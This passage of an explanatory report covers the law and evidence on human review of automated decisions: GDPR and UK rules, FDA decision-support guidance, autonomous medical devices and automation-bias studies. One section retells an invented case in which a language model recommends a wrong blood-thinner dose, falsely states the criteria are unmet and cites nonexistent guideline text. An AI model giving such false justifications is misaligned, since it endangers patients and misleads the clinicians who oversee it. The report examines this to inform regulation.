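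In a larger change, organisations may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone if they have a lawful basis for using the data and provide four safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A right of challenge only helps if someone uses it, so a pupil who does not understand the notice, or is afraid to complain, is left with the machine's decision.

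For health data, the old restrictions largely remain. If a significant decision rests "entirely or partly" on such data, an organisation can automate it only in one of two situations:

- The decision rests entirely on personal data whose use the person has explicitly consented to.
- The decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and in either case there is also a substantial public interest.

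A school may now be able to automate essay marking, but the restriction applies to a dropout tool that takes account of absences due to illness, because the tool relies partly on health data.

The ICO has not yet finalised its guidance on AI and automated decisions. Its consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO planned to publish the final version that summer. But *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026), an ICO report on online advertising, still described the guidance as "forthcoming". The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account and which must include a section on children's data. Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect until 2027.

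### Would the EU's proposals change Article 22?

The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 in the data-protection part of its Digital Omnibus. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of situations in which they are allowed. It would also let an organisation automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

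The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected to the new wording in a joint opinion in February 2026. According to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*, they worry that it would soften the prohibition. They want the law to state the prohibition clearly and to confirm that individuals can invoke Article 22 themselves.

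The contract change would matter more to private clinics and universities than to state services, which rarely rely on contracts. The new structure could affect everyone, because the CJEU relied partly on the current wording when it found a prohibition in principle.

None of this is law yet, so Article 22 still applies in its present form. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the national governments' negotiating position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament would begin once its members had agreed their own position.

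### Two hundred scores a day

Suppose an officer at a regional health authority confirms the priority scores that software gives to physiotherapy referrals. She handles 200 referrals a day, spends about a minute on each and changes two of the scores.

An officer who changes only two of the day's 200 scores may be checking them carefully or rubber-stamping them. If the software gets 1% of scores wrong, the batch contains two errors, and an officer who catches both will change two scores. If it gets 10% wrong, there are 20 errors, and an officer who changes two scores has missed at least 18. The number of changes means little without an estimate of how often the software is wrong. A high number would not prove careful checking either, since an officer could change 20 scores at random.

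The ICO's older advice fits this reasoning. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Routine agreement is a reason to investigate, but whether a decision counts as solely automated depends on what the investigation finds about the reviewers' assessment.

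The average of one minute per case is more informative, though its significance depends on the file. A minute is enough for a half-page referral with three relevant facts, but not for a long letter and ten years of history. The average can also mislead. If the officer spends 20 seconds on each of 190 cases, she has almost 14 minutes for each of the other ten. She may well have decided those ten herself, but that doesn't show that she decided the other 190.

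The following facts would help to show who decided:

| Fact to check | Suggests the officer decided | Suggests the software decided |
|---|---|---|
| What she reads | The referral letter as well as the score | The score alone |
| Her authority | She can change a score herself | She needs a manager's approval to change a score, but not to confirm one |
| Her training | She knows what the score leaves out | She knows only which colour means "urgent" |
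| Timing | Patients get their letters after she has confirmed | Letters go out overnight whether or not she has looked |
| The two changes | She found something in the file | The patients rang to complain |
| Her reasons | She can say why a particular patient can wait | She can say only that the score was low |

If an outside company produces the scores in its own right, the SCHUFA ruling may also apply. In SCHUFA, a low score led to refusal in "almost all cases". The officer here accepts 99% of the scores, but that does not show that she relies on them. An officer who reads each file and reaches her own view before finding that the score matches it has not relied on the score, however often this happens. To distinguish agreement from reliance, the authority would need to know what she would have decided without seeing the score.

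The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so the authority must prove its case. If its best evidence is two hundred signatures, which show only that she was there, a regulator could treat the decisions as the software's. Because the decisions are based on health data, the authority would then need the patients' explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest, in both the EU and the UK. Without either, the decisions would be unlawful even if every score was right.

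## Where do medical regulators draw the line between advising a clinician and replacing one?

Medical device law determines whether a maker must show that its software is safe before selling it, not who made a particular clinical decision. In the United States, this requirement depends partly on whether a clinician can check the software's advice. If she can, the software may not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices.

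Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excludes clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets those criteria and gives the examples below.

| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
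| 1. The software does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor | Uses one blood glucose result from the patient's record | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 2. It displays or analyses medical information | Uses a radiologist's written report | Uses genetic data with no established relevance to the diagnosis |
| 3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Ranks treatment options for an irregular heartbeat | Calculates an insulin dose for the patient to take |
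| 4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on it | Lists treatments for kidney failure and explains how the patient fits the guideline for each | Sounds an alarm for sepsis, when staff must act at once |

Under the first criterion, software that highlights a suspicious spot on a scan is a device even if a radiologist studies the whole image herself, so the criterion has little to do with oversight. Software that analyses five successive heartbeat intervals is also a device, even if it only suggests a follow-up test. The exemption is therefore mainly useful for tools that work from the written record.

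The third criterion excludes anything that advises patients directly, so a symptom checker cannot use this exemption, even though it can count as decision support under AMIA's definition.

### What independent review requires

To meet the fourth criterion, the maker must intend the software to let a clinician examine the basis of its recommendation and reach her own judgement. The FDA recommends giving her four kinds of information:

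- what the software is for, and which clinicians and patients it is meant for
- what data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- how the developers built and tested it, in plain language, with the data they used and the results
- what is known and unknown about this patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

Two of the agency's examples show that whether a tool is exempt can depend on what it discloses. One tool ranks approved treatments for cancer and the other ranks them for depression, both by searching a database of clinical studies. The cancer tool qualifies for the exemption because it provides the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and explains the ranking. The depression tool is a device because it neither provides the full reports nor identifies the closest matches.

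A large training set does not make up for missing explanations. For example, one tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It still counts as a device because the doctor cannot find out which parts of the record it uses, whether the training cases resemble her patients or which variables most affected its suggestion.

The criterion's weakness is that it concerns what the maker intends to make possible. Makers do not routinely have to show whether clinicians actually review anything. At a town hall for industry in March 2026, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that the agency might ask about usability testing if it doubted that a product met the criterion, but he had no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would show whether it did.

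A tool could therefore formally meet the fourth criterion even if its users confirm its scores without opening a file. European device law has the same gap as the American exemption. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law uses a product's intended purpose to distinguish informing a decision from driving one, although an AI system's influence depends on how people behave.

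### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The four statutory criteria stayed the same, but the agency changed how it applies them.

The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool had to offer a list of options, and giving a risk score for a specific disease made it a device. Under the new text, a specific output or directive still fails the third criterion. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. Examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that estimates the risk of future heart disease from a patient's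 weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

Under the guidance, single-answer software remains a device, but the agency has chosen not to enforce device requirements for it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency can therefore reverse that choice later. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's commentary, goes further than the guidance by describing such software as eligible for non-device status.

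The law firm Covington notes that the guidance does not define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". The omission matters in one of the FDA's own examples, software that sorts patients with chronic back pain into a single recommended pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. For many patients, choosing between those two is the decision the doctor has to make. Software that presents only one has already ruled out the other, and the doctor has to notice the missing option herself.

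The other change concerns urgent decisions, which the 2022 guidance dealt with under the third criterion. The new guidance deals with them mainly under the fourth, on the ground that a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. This makes little practical difference, because a tool must still meet the fourth criterion to benefit from enforcement discretion. An urgent recommendation therefore remains subject to FDA oversight even if only one option is appropriate.

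No one has specified how urgent a situation must be for software to lose the exemption. The heart-risk tool loses the exemption if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, but the official at the FDA town hall said that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours disqualifies a tool. He also said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that some alerts may qualify for the exemption. Developers have to judge whether the clinician would have enough time, and the answer could differ between a quiet ward and a crowded one.

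### The case for loosening, and the case against

The best argument for the change is that the old rule produced bad lists of treatments. If a patient has one sensible treatment, adding three poor ones gives the doctor more to read without making her more independent. Covington says the 2022 approach made it hard to satisfy the FDA and follow clinical best practice at the same time, and that many people thought it went beyond what Congress intended. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* reports that Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, spoke of getting out of the way of tools that doctors find useful. Even Gonzalez and Newberger, who have doubts about the new policy, think the agency had sometimes been too strict with low-risk software.

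Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether the agency put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score or a likely diagnosis can harm patients if it hasn't been properly validated. The agency also changed the policy without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for revisions of this size.

Official review does not guarantee good evidence either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these devices, 24% had not been evaluated in a clinical performance study, and only 2% of the investigations were randomised trials. The article also reports that devices authorised without clinical validation were 2.8 times more likely to be recalled, which suggests that asking for such evidence is worthwhile. Software that avoids review does not have to show the FDA any clinical evidence.

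Cooley also objects to the FDA's reasoning about urgency. The FDA says that automation bias increases under time pressure, and the only source it cites is a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. Cooley adds that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The citation is weak support, but an old paper can still be right, and being used to urgent decisions does not give a doctor time to check a machine's reasoning. Experiments are needed to find out whether clinicians catch errors in practice.

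On balance, dropping the padded lists of options was sensible. But it makes the fourth criterion the most important one, because a doctor who sees only one option depends more on being able to tell why it was suggested.

### Can a language model explain itself well enough?

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, make the fourth criterion much harder to apply because they can produce well-written reasons, with references, for any recommendation. The guidance hardly helps, since it mentions AI only in passing, as one of the methods a maker might describe. When asked about LLMs at the town hall, the FDA official said that software using one "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables independent review, which is true but only restates the criterion.

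Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, argues that LLMs fail the test for three reasons. First, an LLM generates its output from a series of probabilities for successive pieces of text, which no doctor can inspect, and it generates any later explanation the same way. Second, its references may be invented or may not support the claim. Third, it usually presents its answer confidently, which hides how uncertain the result is.

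Xu illustrates the danger with an invented case. An 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.7 mg/dL needs the blood thinner apixaban. The drug's prescribing information calls for a reduced dose if a patient meets at least two of three criteria. These are an age of 80 or older, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets all three. The model nevertheless recommends the full dose, with a false statement that the criteria are not met and a citation to guideline text that does not exist. A busy doctor approves the recommendation, and the patient has a severe bleed.

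The case supports Xu's second reason better than the first. The doctor could have found the error in a minute with the real dosing rule and three numbers from the record, without seeing inside the model. "Basis" can mean the process that produced a recommendation or the evidence that justifies it. If the law meant the process in full detail, most machine learning would fail. But the FDA accepts a general summary of the method and puts more emphasis on sources, validation and how the recommendation fits the patient.

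Xu's first reason still matters when there is no simple rule to check. Suppose a model recommends against surgery for a frail patient and gives five accurate reasons. The recommendation may have come from something other than those reasons, such as a pattern in the training data that does not apply to this patient. Checking the five reasons would not reveal this problem. The doctor would have to assess the patient from scratch, so the explanation would save her little work.

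An LLM could therefore plausibly meet the fourth criterion on a narrow task if it shows the actual guideline passage beside the patient's values, lists what is missing and leaves the doctor time to compare them. Its stated reasons alone should not be enough. The maker would also need to test how often the citations support the advice, and ideally whether doctors notice when they do not.

General-purpose models are also hard to keep within a narrow task. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested two popular LLMs and found that, across a range of scenarios, they readily gave the kind of decision support that would make software a medical device. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any LLM for clinical decision support.

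The FDA has begun to consider a different approach. On 18 August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on software that generates text or other content. The paper would rate each software function on two measures. The first is how independently the function operates, from giving information, to directing someone's action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). The second is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*). This approach resembles Liu and Liu's scale but also considers harm, which their scale leaves out.

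The paper also considers testing such devices with a "competency-based approach" inspired by how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed, as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The analogy is limited because a doctor who passes an exam can probably also answer similar questions that were not on it, but an LLM may not be able to. Perhaps for this reason, the paper discusses relying more on monitoring after release. It also raises the question of whether telling patients to "talk to your doctor" makes advice any less directive.

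None of this changes the rules yet. Comments closed on 19 October. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the tools' safety and performance. This is partly a question of professional liability.

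### The UK looks at the product and the workplace

UK law has no equivalent of the four-part American exemption. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), advises that software that only displays reference information is unlikely to be a device, because the clinician relies on her own knowledge. Software that applies its own reasoning to a patient's data, for example to calculate a dose, is likely to be a device even if a clinician checks every result.

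Not every medical device gets outside scrutiny, because makers can certify products in the lowest risk class themselves. Under the 2002 rules, that class has included a good deal of decision-support software.

The National Health Service (NHS) in England adds two clinical safety standards for health IT, whether or not it is legally a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Both organisations must appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician trained in risk management), keep a hazard log, and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

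One hazard of a tool that scores referrals by urgency is that a nurse accepts a low score without reading the letter. Under DCB0129, the maker might reduce this risk by displaying the patient's main symptoms next to the score. Under DCB0160, the hospital has to consider its own circumstances, such as how many referrals the nurse handles on a night shift and what she does when the system is down. If the hospital finds after launch that nurses have stopped opening the letters, it has to revisit the safety case.

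DCB0160 addresses the gap in the American test because it covers how people actually use the software. Its weakness is that the organisation assesses itself. A safety case can list "clinician reviews output" as a control without evidence that the review catches errors, and neither standard requires a clinical trial.

The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. Alastair Denniston, an ophthalmologist who studies medical AI, chairs the commission. It can only advise, so the MHRA or ministers would have to introduce any new duties. The agency also runs the AI Airlock, in which it works with manufacturers on products that do not fit existing rules well.

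The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot license devices, but in January 2024 it published guidance for governments and developers on large multimodal models, which include LLMs. It warns of automation bias and of professionals losing skills they hand over to a model. It recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve these models for health care, that independent auditors examine them after release, and that developers design them for well-defined tasks. This approach relies more on approval and auditing, and less on the doctor who reads the output, than the American exemption does.

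### Devices that may act alone

Under device law, a maker must usually either ensure that a clinician can judge the case independently or prove that the device is safe without one. An autonomous device's result takes effect without a clinician interpreting the case, so its maker must provide that proof.

Diabetic eye screening is the best-established example. Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices anything, and many patients miss their eye examinations. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect this damage in primary care. A staff member photographs the retina, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, without needing a clinician to interpret the photographs.

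The evidence came from a trial that the device's maker funded at ten American primary care sites. Researchers compared the software's results with those of an independent reading centre that used more extensive imaging. The software detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease (87%) and correctly gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 patients without it (90%). The researchers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

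These results also show a risk of autonomy. Of the 581 patients the software gave a negative result, 25, or about one in 23, had the disease. This risk is tolerable mainly because the damage usually develops slowly and the patient should return in a year. The same miss rate would be far worse in a test for stroke.

The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who did not already have a diagnosis of retinal disease, and only a specified camera. If the photographs are too poor, the software should give no result, and the patient needs another examination. People still do important work before and after the software's decision. Staff check that the patient is eligible and take usable pictures, and a specialist examines anyone the software refers, but nobody immediately checks the negative results.

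In the UK, Skin Analytics' DERM software assesses skin lesions that a family doctor has referred as possible cancer. A health worker photographs the lesion through a magnifying lens, and the software classifies it as benign or needing a specialist. At first, some NHS hospitals had a dermatologist review the cases that DERM marked for discharge. In the autonomous version, patients with benign results can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist seeing the image.

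In 2025, DERM received certification for autonomous use in the EU's highest device class. The same year, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, supported its use while the NHS collects more evidence over three years. NICE was concerned about the shortage of data on people with black or brown skin. This shortage matters more when software discharges patients by itself, because no dermatologist is involved who could take extra care with these patients.

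The FDA has also cleared UpDoc, a device in which an LLM talks to patients about their insulin. The clearance came in September 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA clears first LLM as a medical device*. The LLM holds the conversation and logs blood sugar and symptoms, but a separate service carries out dosing instructions set by a physician. Topflight Apps, a software developer, notes that the FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, a device from 2019 that adjusts insulin autonomously. The physician writes the dosing rule but does not approve each dose, so the LLM does not have to make the medical judgement.

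### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has taken a less conventional route. Its AI office can relax particular state rules for a trial period, and in January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. Patients answer questions about their health, and the software either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician.

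Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they take effect. Once the software has passed this probation period, it can issue renewals in that class on its own, and oversight moves from case-by-case review to sampled review.

A probation period is a good idea, but 250 cases can rule out only fairly common errors. Even if 12 in every thousand renewals were wrong, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no errors in 250, assuming the reviewers catch every mistake. Many of these errors would do no harm, because a clinician originally chose the drug and the patient already takes it. Serious errors are likely to involve a change in the patient, such as a pregnancy, failing kidneys or a new medicine, and a small sample may include very few such patients.

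Doctronic also reported that its system's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is the company's own figure, and it concerns urgent-care treatment plans rather than prescription renewals. A study of renewals would have to follow patients whose prescriptions the system renewed and compare them with patients whose doctors renewed theirs.

Utah can relax its own rules on medical practice but not federal device law, and the FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. The state planned a one-year pilot, so early 2027 is the natural time to decide whether the results justify continuing it.

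### Keeping an act for humans

Illinois made the opposite choice for psychotherapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, forbids anyone to provide therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or detect their emotions or mental states. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

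The law still allows a therapist to use AI for support, including scheduling appointments, handling bills and helping with notes. The client must give written consent if the therapist records or transcribes a session for this purpose. AI may also draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, though her signature alone would not prove that she had reviewed it.

Supporters of the ban can point out that people who seek therapy are often vulnerable, and that a chatbot may miss a crisis or encourage a harmful belief. The main objection is that therapists are scarce, so for some people the alternative to a chatbot is no treatment. The law does not cover religious counselling, peer support or self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy, so a company may be able to offer much the same conversation without calling it therapy.

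The Illinois law also provides no way to lift the ban if better evidence emerges. A maker of eye-screening software can run a trial and ask the FDA to let the software work without a clinician, but a therapy chatbot that matched therapists in every trial would still be illegal in Illinois. This is hard to defend if the ban exists because chatbots are unsafe, and in that case the legislature should say what evidence would change its mind. The ban makes more sense if therapy is partly a relationship with a person who can be held responsible, since a clinical trial could not show that software provides that.

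## Do professionals catch the AI's mistakes?

Professionals catch some of an AI tool's mistakes, but in experiments where researchers deliberately gave participants wrong AI advice, many followed it. Reviewers can also change a correct result into a wrong one, a risk that oversight rules seldom mention.

### When does review reduce errors?

Suppose a tool's outputs are wrong at rate *e*. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, but she also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. The final error rate is:

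*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The left-hand part represents the errors the reviewer misses, and the right-hand part represents the errors she introduces. If 5% of 1,000 outputs are wrong and she catches 60% of those 50 errors, 20 remain. If she also overturns 2% of the 950 correct outputs, she adds 19 errors, for a total of 39, or 3.9%. If she catches only 30%, 35 errors remain and she still adds 19, so the error rate is 5.4%, higher than the 5% without her review. These inputs are invented, as are the others in the table.

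| Tool's error rate (*e*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct outputs overturned (*f*) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 2% | 15.6% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 30% | 2% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Review lowers the error rate only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *c* is the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer corrects, *f* is the share of its correct outputs that she overturns, and *e* is the tool's error rate. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, *c* has to be more than 19 times as large as *f*. If it is wrong 1% of the time, *c* has to be more than 99 times as large, so a reviewer who overturns 2% of the correct outputs raises the error rate even if she catches every error. The reviewer of an accurate tool therefore has to overturn very few correct outputs, and she sees few errors to practise on.

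The formula counts every error equally, although missing a cancer is much worse than calling a healthy woman back for another scan. It also treats *c* and *f* as independent, but a hospital that tells its staff to be more suspicious will probably raise both. Finally, it needs a right answer, which an essay may not have. If two experienced teachers would give the same essay 13 and 15, a teacher who changes the software's 14 to a 15 has neither corrected an error nor made one.

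### What happens when researchers plant mistakes?

Researchers often plant errors to measure how many of them people catch. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

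When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

The formula can be applied roughly to these results. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases. Inexperienced radiologists corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions and departed from about a fifth of the correct ones, which gives a final error rate of about 38%. They would have made fewer errors by accepting every suggestion. For the very experienced radiologists, the error rate is about 29%, almost the same as for the suggestions alone. However, BI-RADS is a fine-grained scale, and choosing a neighbouring category counts as an error here.

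The experiment does not show how often a hospital's own staff will be misled. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of tools in clinical use, and the answers had no real consequences. Every test reading also came with a suggestion, so the experiment compares good advice with bad advice but does not show how the same radiologists would have done alone. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

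Experience seems to help, but studies differ on how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels, with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false AI findings as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. This is more encouraging than the mammography result, but nine readers are too few to show that senior doctors are never misled by AI.

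A tool can also mislead people by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, so the size of the drop may be different in ordinary screening. But if people look less carefully where the software has marked nothing, asking them to check its alerts will not be enough to catch its mistakes.

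### Doctors and faulty language-model advice

Large language models give fluent reasons for their advice, which may make it more persuasive than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

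The doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty advice averaged 73.3%. This difference probably understates the effect of a bad recommendation, because the averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the faulty cases was about 23 percentage points.

All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so training did not prevent the problem. But as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so it does not show that the training was useless.

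*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, in which 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six cases. All of them received the model's recommendations, with errors planted in three cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on assessments by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The result suggests that a warning about a particular case can help, but other models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. Models trained on similar material may make the same natural mistakes, and the light would then be green for a wrong recommendation.

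GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1 are no longer the newest models, but this matters little for these two trials, because the researchers wrote the errors and measured how doctors responded. A better model makes fewer mistakes, which lowers *e*, but it does not make doctors better at noticing the mistakes that remain. Doctors' tendency to follow wrong advice may not be specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

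The exact percentages are less likely to hold outside these experiments, where between 30% and 50% of the recommendations in the test cases were wrong. A doctor whose software is wrong once in 200 cases may become less watchful than the participants, or a rare mistake may stand out more to her because she knows the tool well.

All these participants were health professionals. A teacher who sees a proposed mark before reading the essay may be influenced in the same way, since the mark is also advice from a source she has reason to trust. But the 20% in the mammography study and the 73% in Pakistan don't measure how often she would accept a wrong mark.

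### What the wider research measures

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments on combinations of humans and AI, in medicine and many other fields. On average, the combinations did better than humans alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. They tended to fall short of that better performer when making decisions and to beat it when creating content. Adding the AI usually helped when the humans were better than it, but the combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This makes sense, because someone who knows more than the tool can tell when to ignore it.

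The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most tested systems that are now obsolete, but later medical reviews have reached similar conclusions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone, though they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

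Another review, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare: 1 + 1 > 2?*, reports greater benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first, according to its abstract, which the retired family doctor Fitton reposted on a health forum. This complicates the common advice that doctors should decide before seeing the AI's answer. Junior clinicians also gained more than senior ones. Both results concern average performance, which early advice will raise if the AI is usually right, so they do not show which arrangement helps clinicians catch the AI's mistakes.

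*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent overview, reviews 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. In 121 studies (about 86%), the results favoured the combination of human and AI. The reviewers warn against treating this figure as a measure of how well such combinations work, because the "results" ranged from finding more fractures to staff liking the software. Of the 140 studies, 54 did not compare people with AI against people without it.

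The review also found a gap between what oversight rules such as the EU AI Act require of people and what researchers test. Studies often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely included them in the main evaluation. Only 57 studies measured trust directly, and most of these asked people how much they trusted the system. Seventeen observed what people did, such as how often they overrode the system, and six measured whether people's trust matched its accuracy.

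Suppose doctors diagnose 85% of cases correctly by themselves, and an AI tool diagnoses 95% correctly. If the doctors accept everything the tool suggests, their accuracy rises by ten percentage points, although they catch none of its mistakes. A study that reports only average accuracy would count this as successful human–AI collaboration. To evaluate the doctors' oversight, the study would have to report separately what they did when the tool was right and when it was wrong.

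Evidence about patient outcomes is also scarce. Only four of the 26 studies on treatment decisions used them to measure effectiveness. The largest group, 88 studies, concerned diagnostic interpretation, such as reading scans, so researchers know much more about that than about treatment or triage. Only 11 covered administrative work and documentation, where the reviewer's job is to find errors in a draft.

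### Do people lose the skill to check?

Reviewers could also catch a smaller share of errors over time if they get out of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible adenomas on the screen as the doctor works. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share found to have an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

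In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), roughly 39 fewer patients than at the earlier rate.

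Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the AI, so the fall in detection has several possible explanations. The most obvious is that the doctors had come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them. Detection might also have fallen over those months anyway, for seasonal or other reasons. The patients may have differed too. If staff tended to use the AI for patients at higher risk, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for several differences, but they could only adjust for differences that someone had recorded.

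Even if AI did cause the fall, the study does not show whether the doctors lost skill or paid less attention because they had become used to help. Reduced attention might be quicker to reverse than lost skill. Three months of data cannot show whether the effect lasts. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then have all of them work without it.

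On balance, this is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but not yet a good reason to keep AI out of colonoscopy. The two detection figures come from different patients and centres, so subtracting one from the other would be wrong. Still, if AI helps as much as the randomised trial suggests, a centre that uses it for nearly every patient could find more adenomas overall, even if its doctors do worse on the few days without it. The loss of unaided skill would matter more for oversight, because a doctor who no longer searches for herself is less likely to see an adenoma that the software missed.

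### The case against routine review

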